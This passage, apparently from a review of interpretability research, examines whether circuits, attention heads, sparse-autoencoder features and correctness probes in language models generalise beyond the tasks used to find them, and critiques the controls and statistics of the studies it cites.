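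Makou and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which circuits look different but do the same job. In their task of copying from a repeated sequence, they varied only how common the words were in the training text. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew words three times from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control group, which gave 75 circuits. They found each circuit by starting with the whole model and repeatedly removing connections that made little difference to the output.

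In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average, but circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by just 0.39. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the search procedure, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To test whether connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped mainly with that band, the researchers added them to a core of connections common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one band's connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the connections' own band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach almost all of the full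 circuits' accuracy.

They also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This shows that the model stores answers in the same form for rare and common words. But they made the replacement in a late layer, where the model may already have worked out the answer, so it could have computed the answers for rare and common words in different ways.

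To check whether the tests could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to give a memorised answer based only on the final word. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. The tests can therefore detect a clear separation. They might still miss a difference in which token positions a connection is used at, because the search keeps or removes each connection at all positions together.

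Test results also depend on how strictly researchers disable the rest of the model. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing connections, the source-level test keeps all 50. For the common core in Pythia-1.4B, switching to the source-level test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

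Studies of attention heads often use the looser test. For example, Hong and colleagues got a score of 0.94 for 13 heads in Gemma by letting those heads run normally with all their connections, so the score is weak evidence about which connections matter.

### Why both results can be right

Makou and colleagues changed which words the model had to copy but kept the rule the same. Many of Rai and colleagues' changes affected what the model had to do, such as keeping track of three names instead of two. The two studies agree where they overlap. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task is very close to the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

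The copying results also suggest caution about the 86 one-way pairs, because one-way transfer does not require a second mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. This would probably count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' rule. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

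A faithful circuit may contain several mechanisms, and different circuits may carry out the same mechanism. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to find a circuit for each condition separately, then test every circuit on every condition. Searching for one circuit on all the data can't reveal a mixture of mechanisms, and researchers who compare only the lists of connections may mistake noise in the search for a difference in the model.

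Success on every condition doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. The full model passes trivially, and a circuit that combines those for addition and entity binding would pass on both tasks. The test is most informative when each circuit is small and was found using a single condition.

Ni and colleagues didn't test their eight circuits in this way. Their interventions suggest that the True and False heads push the answer in the same direction on several tasks. The rest of the computation may still differ between tasks, or the heads may respond to different information in each.

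### Circuit stability as a sign of generalisation

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids a sharp boundary between what is in a circuit and what is outside it. Instead, every edge $e$ gets a number for its importance on a given kind of problem:

$$c(e) = \text{average of } \left[L(\text{model without } e) - L(\text{model})\right]$$

where $L$ measures performance. To compare two kinds of problem, Sun ranks the edges by importance on each and computes the correlation between the rankings. If three edges have importances of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on one kind and 0.5, 0.4 and 0 on the other, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. A model's circuit is stable if this correlation is high on average across the kinds of problem that make up a task.

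A model that has learned a general method should use it throughout. Sun tested this with addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing the problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. When Sun linked kinds with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from those with a longer second number.

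Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that had learned this could swap the numbers and treat problems with the longer number first the same as problems with the longer number second. Gemma-2-2B was generally more accurate when the first number was longer, and for some pairs of lengths, reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Within each group, accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got longer.

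Makou and colleagues showed that circuits can differ without any difference in function, so the accuracy gap makes the structural difference more convincing than it would be alone. But the link is a correlation within one model. Failing on hard problems may itself change the model's importance scores, in which case the errors would cause the instability rather than result from it. The number of groups also depends on the threshold, since a threshold of 0.4 would have put all 64 kinds in a single group.

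Sun reports that stability also predicted generalisation on Boolean expressions and sports questions, and that asking a model to reason in writing could make its circuit more stable. If stability works as a predictor, it could help users notice when a model handles some kinds of problem differently from the kinds researchers checked, though it would not show which method is correct.

### The same task in different model families

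Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the circuit behind number comparisons in six models. Each model answered prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" with at least 98% accuracy. Each prompt had a matching one with the two numbers swapped, which switched the right answer between "Yes" and "No".

In Qwen2.5-3B, patching head 24.5 recovered 37% of the gap between the two prompts and patching head 24.7 recovered 20%, while no other head recovered more than 7%. An earlier head, 20.12, fed information to both. Steering along the main direction in either head's output often reversed the answer. The other three Qwen models also had one or two leading heads with a similar role, though in different layers.

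Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B seemed to work differently from the Qwen models. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" separated only after the layer with the leading heads. In Llama and Gemma, they were at least partly separate before that layer, so the leading heads seem to amplify a signal that other components have produced.

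The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the circuit within Qwen. Two directions capture only part of the residual stream, so the Qwen models could also represent the answer earlier, along directions that vary less. The patching results do not clearly separate the families either. The leading head recovered 23% of the gap in Llama and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B, and the second head recovered 9% and 13%, so by this measure Llama's computation is at least as concentrated. Only Gemma looks clearly more distributed, with no head recovering more than about 8%.

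Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, because they found no clear starting point in Llama or Gemma. We therefore can't tell from their study whether Llama and Gemma use a different algorithm or the same one spread over more components. Either would be a problem for monitoring, because a reading that depends on one or two heads in Qwen may have no counterpart in Gemma.

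Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes a more precise vocabulary for such comparisons. Components in two models can correspond in five ways:

| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which those components appear |
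| Positional | Their location, such as a middle layer |
| Relational | Their connections to other components |
| Configurational | A similar pattern in the model's weights or activations |

Heads in different models can be matched in position only by layer, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The logic heads in Gemma and Mistral correspond in function and largely in their connections, but less closely in position. Ni and colleagues' claim that True and False heads are universal rests mainly on function.

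Trott tested two of these kinds of correspondence on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs for each size differed only in their random starting point. These heads nearly always appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token. The layer they appeared in varied more, even between runs of the same size. Like the induction score, the test measured only where heads attend.

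Trott argues that a mechanism is more likely to recur across models if it directly helps predict the next token and if researchers didn't define it by an abstract human concept. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which are about the simplest heads one could choose, fit this description well. Heads that represent truth values fit it less well, so there is less reason to expect them in every model.

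## Attention heads tested outside the task that identified them

A head that appears in the circuits for two tasks may do a different job in each, so researchers have to test what it does on the new task. Such tests can provide three grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. The head's activity still predicts the right answer on the new data.
2. Removing the head lowers accuracy on the new data more than removing random heads does.
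3. Changing the head's activity moves the answer in the direction that its supposed role predicts.

A head's activity can predict a model's answer without influencing it. Removing the head can show that the model depends on it, but not what the head does, since a head that finds the relevant sentence may be as necessary as one that evaluates it. Testing the head's role requires changing its activity and checking whether the answer shifts in the predicted direction. For the True and False heads in Vicuna-33B, the SNLI test provided only predictive evidence, the weakest of these three kinds, and it used a classifier newly trained on that dataset.

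### Query-key scores

Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, looked for heads that distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. They gave a model some premises, a statement and a candidate answer $a$, either "true" or "false", and computed a score for each head:

$$S(a) = q_a \cdot k_s$$

Here $q_a$ is the head's query at the answer word and $k_s$ is its key at the line break just after the statement. The score measures how well the two match, without any adjustment for position. If the score is 3.1 for "true" and 2.4 for "false", the head's prediction is "true". The score doesn't use the head's value vectors, so it doesn't measure what the head copies.

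The heads were chosen on ProntoQA-OOD, a synthetic benchmark about invented categories. A typical item states that impuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are numpuses and Polly is an impus, then asks whether Polly is a numpus. A statement counts as true if it is true given the premises. For each version of the task, the head with the highest accuracy on 600 examples was selected and tested on the rest. Every statement was also paired with its negation, so a head couldn't succeed just by detecting "not".

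The best of many heads scores well partly by luck. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 784 heads, and even if all of them performed at chance, the best would get about 56% of 600 examples right. On new five-step problems using only modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), the best head was 84% accurate, compared with 63% for the model's own answers. On one-step problems, both were about 98% accurate. The model's "own answer" was whichever of the two words it assigned the higher probability straight after the question, which is a harsh test for a model trained to reason at length first.

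### Five heads on two new datasets

Tulchinskii and colleagues then applied five of the heads, unchanged, to two other datasets. In PARARULE Plus, a model might read that Harry is strong, strong people are smart and all smart people are quiet, and have to say whether Harry is quiet. Extended-Multi-LogiEval has short everyday scenarios with yes/no questions, such as whether a man who uses a fishing rod catches fish. The table gives the range of accuracy across problems of different depth:

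| Head in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | PARARULE Plus | Extended-Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| 22.26 | 55–74% | 51–54% |
| 22.24 | 61–66% | 55–66% |
| 25.22 | 54–62% | 48–52% |
| 21.12 | 45–52% | 57–77% |
| 22.16 | 24–34% | 47–53% |
| The model's own answers | 45–52% | 48–52% |

The paper presents head 22.26 as a logic head that generalises across datasets, but it was barely better than guessing on Extended-Multi-LogiEval. Head 22.24 is a better example of generalisation because it beat the model's own answers at every depth on both datasets, although those answers were no better than guessing.

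Head 22.16 did well on ProntoQA-OOD but was usually wrong on PARARULE Plus. Reversing its PARARULE Plus predictions would give 66–76% accuracy, so its score is informative, but one would need labelled answers from that dataset to know to reverse them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 22.9 was right on 71–80% of PARARULE Plus items but only 24–45% of Extended-Multi-LogiEval items. The SNLI test of the True and False heads could have missed such a reversal.

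These transfers are also between artificial formats. Programs generated the first two datasets, and GPT-4o wrote most of the third by filling in fixed logical schemes. As a partial exception, Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the selection on 600 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and head 22.26 was again among the top five. The five heads chosen on FOLIO averaged about 59% on PARARULE Plus, compared with 49% for the top five from ProntoQA-OOD, partly because the ProntoQA-OOD group included the reversed head. FOLIO problems still come with a neat list of premises and a single conclusion, unlike most arguments outside logic courses.

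### Removing the heads with the best scores

To test whether a model uses such heads, the researchers set the outputs of the ten best heads in Llama-3-8B to zero. Accuracy on one-step modus ponens fell from 86.3% to 81.4%. Removing ten random heads lowered it to 84.7% on average, with a spread of about 2 points across seven random draws. Removing the best heads therefore reduced accuracy more, but the difference was only about one and a half times that spread. When the problems mixed all the rules of logic, removing the ten best heads raised one-step accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%, while removing random heads hardly changed it.

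The paper's main text also reports a much larger drop, from 86.3% to 73.4%, on one-step problems with one irrelevant premise. But its appendix and another table both give the starting accuracy as 74.0%, so the real drop was probably less than a point. The appendix covers 15 versions of the task. Removing the ten best heads left accuracy lower than removing ten random heads in ten of those versions, and higher in the other five.

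The researchers removed these heads only on ProntoQA-OOD, the dataset they had used to find them. On the new datasets, they tested only whether the scores predict the answer.

Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that a model might improve without its best logic heads because different parts of the task, such as applying rules and ignoring irrelevant premises, may conflict. Another possible explanation is that the heads have opposite effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and divided the heads that respond to a rule demonstrated in the prompt into those that support the right answer and those that suppress it. A query-key score can't separate the two kinds because it leaves out what a head writes.

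Choosing heads by where they attend has a similar problem. An earlier study had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend to the wrong noun in sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" or "made". On their scale, 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject. The intervention lowered the average only from 0.94 to 0.72.

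A control repeated the experiment with 500 random sets of four heads. On a measure of only the two chosen continuations, a random set had a larger effect than the identified heads in 12% of resampled comparisons, too many to rule out chance. On a measure based on the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.5%. So heads that almost perfectly fit the description "finds the subject" had at most modestly more influence than random heads on how the model interpreted the sentence.

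### Scoring heads by what they write

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduced LOCOS, a method that includes an attention head's output in its score. The paper used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long text. The question doesn't repeat the needle's wording. For example, the needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Who has been to France?"

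A head could attend strongly to "Eiffel Tower" and write nothing that helps the model answer "Yuki". Another could attend weakly but write something that strongly favours "Yuki". For each token $j$ in the text, LOCOS computes how much the head directly adds to the logit of the right answer $y$ by reading that token:

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot (a_j W_O v_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if all its attention went to token $j$, and $u_y$ is the residual-stream direction that raises the logit of $y$. In the paper's illustration, one head has an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes about 0, while another has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

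LOCOS then subtracts the head's average contribution per token of other text, multiplied by the number of tokens in the needle. Suppose a head contributes 1.3 from a 10-token needle and 20 from the other 1,000 tokens. Ten of those other tokens contribute 0.2 on average, so the head's score is 1.1. This step lowers the rank of heads that promote the answer regardless of which text they attend to.

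Gema and colleagues disabled attention heads by replacing each head's query with its average query, so that the query no longer varied with the input. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-ranked of the model's 1,152 heads reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero on held-out NoLiMa questions. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older score based on attention and copying reduced it only to 0.292.

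They then disabled the same 50 heads on two benchmarks that had not been used to choose them. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs. BABILong requires a model to track an object as people move it, with the relevant sentences scattered through an unrelated story. Accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05. This is strong evidence that disabling these particular heads harms accuracy on new tasks.

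The result is less consistent in other models. Across six models and two benchmarks, disabling the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of the 12 combinations, but it was the most damaging of the tested ablations in only six of them. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the older score lowered accuracy more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

LOCOS picks heads because they raise the logit of the right answer, which could by itself explain why disabling them does harm. To check this, Gema and colleagues also disabled the lowest-ranked heads, which contribute just as strongly to the right answer but mainly from text outside the needle. This did no more harm than disabling random heads. Disabling the top heads also left performance near normal on simple arithmetic and on facts the model already knew, such as which country Paris is in, so the damage isn't general.

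The heads matter as a group, however. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten. The LOCOS heads are also retrieval heads, and a model that can't find the relevant paragraph will fail a reasoning question even if it can still judge what follows from that paragraph. The drop on MuSiQue is therefore not evidence that these heads evaluate truth.

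### From artificial tests to ordinary documents

Retrieval heads have also passed tests on ordinary text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified them with artificial tests in which a model had to repeat an out-of-place sentence, such as one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, from the middle of a long text. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that receive the head's strongest attention when the model is about to write them. Only 3–6% of heads in each model scored above 0.1.

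Wu and colleagues then disabled the retrieval heads in Mistral-7B while it answered questions that GPT-4 had written about recent news articles. This lowered its score by up to 23%, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. They also tried general-knowledge, multi-paragraph and school mathematics questions. Disabling retrieval heads hardly affected performance on these when the model answered immediately, but lowered it substantially when the model reasoned in writing first, because the model lost track of information in the question.

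*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that process both text and images. Disabling heads found in controlled tests cut scores from 48.2% to 5.7% on questions about long documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on questions about slides, far more than disabling random heads did. It also lowered average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, by 24 points when the models answered immediately and by 39 points when they wrote out their reasoning. Writing out the reasoning gives a model more chances to look back at the source, but also more steps at which the damage can accumulate.

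Researchers can identify attention heads using an artificial task and then show that a model depends on them when processing real documents. No one appears to have published such an experiment for heads that supposedly represent truth values. Nguyen and colleagues' test of their deduction heads on general-knowledge questions comes closest, but it doesn't show that the heads performed the same function on those questions as in the deductions.

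The same attention heads may work less well in one setting than another. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained the attention heads of Llama-3-8B to handle longer texts, using either real questions or artificial substitutes. On MuSiQue, the model scored 0.22 without this training, 0.32 after training on lookups in lists of random codes, and 0.45 after training on real questions. Artificial and real data developed largely the same retrieval heads, but the artificial data developed them less effectively.

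### Heads that emerge during reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared models before and after training to reason at length. They extracted a circuit from each version and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the trained model's circuit. Training on worked solutions produced many emergent heads, most of which remained. Reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers produced fewer, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell.

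Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. They also disabled heads that appeared only in the circuit from the untrained model. The table shows the percentage of right answers on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on sets of science questions (GPQA) and easier competition problems (AMC):

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Disabled heads | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
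|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Untrained model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Untrained model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Disabling emergent heads consistently made performance worse only in the smaller model, though the paper states the result without that limit. In the smaller model, the drop on AIME 2024 was one problem, and disabling the untrained model's heads did more harm on GPQA and AMC. The larger model solved four more AIME 2024 problems without its emergent heads. The experiment badly needs a comparison with random heads, which it lacks, because disabling a few heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the smaller model's score to zero on all four benchmarks.

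Park and colleagues found the heads by contrasting the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from the reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" from the ordinary one. This is also a concern, because a head could differ between the two by responding to a conversational opening.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) compares randomly chosen heads with "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to 28% when they were receiver heads and to 37% when they were chosen at random. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. The receiver heads are somewhat more important than others, but the model doesn't depend on any small group of them.

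### Heads labelled by function

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to assign attention heads to eight functions, including retrieval, calculation and logical reasoning. They had GPT-4o split questions from five datasets into 3,402 smaller ones and label each with one function, and people then checked the results. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the activity of all the heads, and assigned to each function the heads that most influenced the classifier's prediction of it.

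When researchers almost switched off the logical-reasoning heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 5% of its answers to logic questions counted as correct, compared with 55% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 22% and 20%, so the supposed logic heads mattered no more than random ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the calculation heads harmed calculation less than suppressing random heads did.

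The researchers also tested the heads on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Suppressing the calculation heads cut accuracy from 82% to 38% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3-8B. The paper reports no random control for this test, and GSM8K was one of the five sources for the questions used to find the heads.

They then shifted the calculation heads' activity towards its average on correctly answered questions, which is a closer test of what those heads do. Accuracy rose by at most two percentage points. Shifting the heads for understanding meaning in the same way helped about as much, so the gains don't show that either group performs the function it is named after.

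In everyday reasoning, the important heads may not be the ones that respond to logical structure. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave models problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around" and asked whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the right answer, but replacing the painting with a mountain doesn't. They patched each head with its activity from each kind of altered prompt to see which change it was more sensitive to.

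In Gemma-4-12B, removing the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content made the model's pattern of right and wrong answers much less like people's. Removing the heads most sensitive to the logical relation affected this resemblance less than removing random heads did. Across 15 models, removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more. Studdiford and Lupyan found and tested the heads on the same kind of problem, so this isn't evidence of transfer, but it suggests why transfer might fail. Models seem to rely heavily on content when it is available, and synthetic logic tasks often use invented words to keep content from influencing the answer.

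### "Reasoning features" that track wording

Some of the clearest evidence that a component can appear to be involved in reasoning while responding to particular words comes from research on features, not attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers often call a feature a reasoning feature if it is much more active on written reasoning than on other text.

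In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features with the largest such difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. This significantly activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. The 45% figure includes small effects, but 23–66% of the features showed a large increase in the 14 combinations covered in the main text.

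For each of 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what activates the feature, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The test was demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature had to stay active when the same reasoning appeared in different words. Ma, Liang and colleagues also point out that a model might spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the test alone. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about choosing components by comparing reasoning with other text. Park and colleagues chose heads in a similar way, and it would be easy to run the same kind of check on those heads. If an emergent head became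 as active when "Okay, so I have this problem" appeared at the top of a recipe, it would probably be responding to the phrase.

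## Signals of correctness in long written solutions

Someone who relies on a long solution needs to know whether the model's reasoning will lead to the right answer, which is a different question from whether a given statement is true. Most experiments on this question call a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one, so the label describes the whole solution and not any single step. A solution with a mistaken step can end in the right answer, and a failed solution usually contains many correct steps.

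### Predicting a wrong answer

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models solve competition math problems from the MATH dataset in numbered steps. For each model, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the solution and trained a linear probe on 100 problems to predict whether the final answer was wrong. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of about 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings, from 1 to 5, reached only 0.67 because they averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Agreement among five separate attempts reached 0.82.

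The results for other models vary widely. In cross-validation, a probe scores only problems that it did not train on, but all of them come from the original 100:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | not reported |
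| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B solved only about half as many problems as Qwen2.5-7B. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens for written reasoning, so the larger model may have reached it more often. If unfinished solutions counted as wrong, a probe at the last token could score well just by detecting them. All five models with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.9 solved at most 53% of the problems, which fits this explanation.

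Token limits can change correctness labels a great deal. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) gave a small reasoning model 224 tokens for each school mathematics problem and counted 61% of its answers as correct. When the model had 448 tokens, 94% of the answers it completed were correct.

Yuan and colleagues also probed the state of Qwen2.5-3B at the end of the first step, before most mistakes could have happened. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only word counts from that step. They conclude that the model detects errors that it doesn't reveal. But the 0.79 comes from only 89 solutions, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84, and word counts capture little of the mathematics. Before the model has made a mistake, the probe is also more likely to be detecting a hard problem than an error.

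In Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap in the probe's score between right and wrong solutions grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later on. This would be expected if the probe responded to mistakes as they happened. In the 3B model, the gap was largest at the first step, where it was 0.41.

In one example, a farmer has 52 cows that each give five litres of milk a day. To get the weekly total, the model multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7, then rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave the solution a 93% chance of being wrong. This warning is useful, but a reader could spot the mistake without it, and the probe would add more when the text shows no obvious error.

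### Hard problems and bad solutions

A probe can predict many failures just by detecting that a problem is hard. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 MATH problems, half of them easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, about the length of "Okay, so I", a probe predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84.

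The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 72.6% of its right answers and 18.0% of its wrong answers were therefore to easy problems. Someone who ranked every easy problem above every hard one, without looking at the model at all, would achieve

$$0.726 \times 0.820 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.726 \times 0.180 + 0.274 \times 0.820\right) \approx 0.77$$

where the second term counts ties as half. David's probe did better than this, and it still had an AUROC of 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each half, so these figures don't show that the probe was reading anything about the solution.

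Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem avoids this difficulty. Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, 13 to 24 per model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. In the 14B model, the scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.45. In the DeepSeek model, right solutions had a higher average error score than wrong ones, though with 14 problems this could easily be chance.

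Kirin's tests are more careful. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. It had to classify a statement as true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probability the model assigned to its own tokens.

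On a second, harder set of questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the comparison, such as its length and the number of proof steps it needed. Together, these facts and the token probabilities reached 0.68, the same as the probe. But difficulty didn't explain all of the probe's performance, since the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

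A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of those pairs, so the text was about as informative as the internal state on this task. Both mostly detected answers that would soon reach a wrong conclusion. Across all 237 such pairs, the probe succeeded in 76% of those where the wrong answer came first and 52% of the others. On school mathematics, the probe chose the right solution in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

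### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the models' answers in four ways, found no substantial gain, and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Only two of the four changed the models' internal states, so only those two could test whether the signal is causal.

Another attempt was to generate 12 solutions to each problem and choose the one with the lowest error score. With Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. With the 7B model, it gave 70%, slightly below the 72% for a random choice. Always choosing a correct solution when one existed would have given 88% for the 3B model and 91% for the 7B model. These results show that the probe is poor at comparing solutions to the same problem, as expected if it mostly measures difficulty. They do not show whether the model uses the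 signal.

They also asked the models to revise their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three percentage points in both models. Revising only the wrong solutions, which requires knowing the right answers, raised it by one point. Even a probe that detected every error would have been almost useless here, because the models could rarely repair their mistakes when asked to.

The steering experiment subtracted the probe's direction $w$ from the state $h$:

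$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot w)\,w$$

If $w$ has length 1, setting $\alpha$ to 1 ablates the direction, and setting it to 8 reverses the state's component along $w$ and makes it seven times as large. At $\alpha = 8$, accuracy rose from 60% to 64% in the 7B model and fell from 53% to 47% in the 3B model. Smaller values of $\alpha$ changed accuracy by at most three points. A direction that is good for reading a state is often poor for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness, so another direction might still work.

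In the patching experiment, Yuan and colleagues took problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and inserted states from a correct solution into a new attempt. Fully replacing the original state lowered accuracy from 65% to 35% in the 3B model and left it at 33% in the 7B model. Averaging the original and inserted states lowered accuracy to 0% in the 3B model and 7% in the 7B model. They regard this drop as the best evidence that the signal has no causal role.

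A simpler explanation for the collapse is that averaging two states produces one that neither solution would contain, and even an intact state may not fit the solution it is copied into. Suppose the model has just computed the number of apples in one solution and their price in the other. Copying a state between them at that point would bring the wrong quantity into the calculation, whether or not the state also carried a signal about errors. A useful control would be to swap states between two correct solutions. If accuracy fell just as far, the damage would have nothing to do with correctness.

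A more targeted version of the experiment subtracted only the probe's error direction. This raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% at both strengths, while the 3B model's accuracy stayed at 65% or fell to 61%. Yuan and colleagues don't state the number of problems, but all of the 7B model's percentages fit a sample of 15, which would mean it went from five right answers to seven. Two extra answers are far too few to show that the intervention works, and they also make the experiment poor support for the claim that the signal cannot affect the outcome.

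### An arithmetic game with a label for every step

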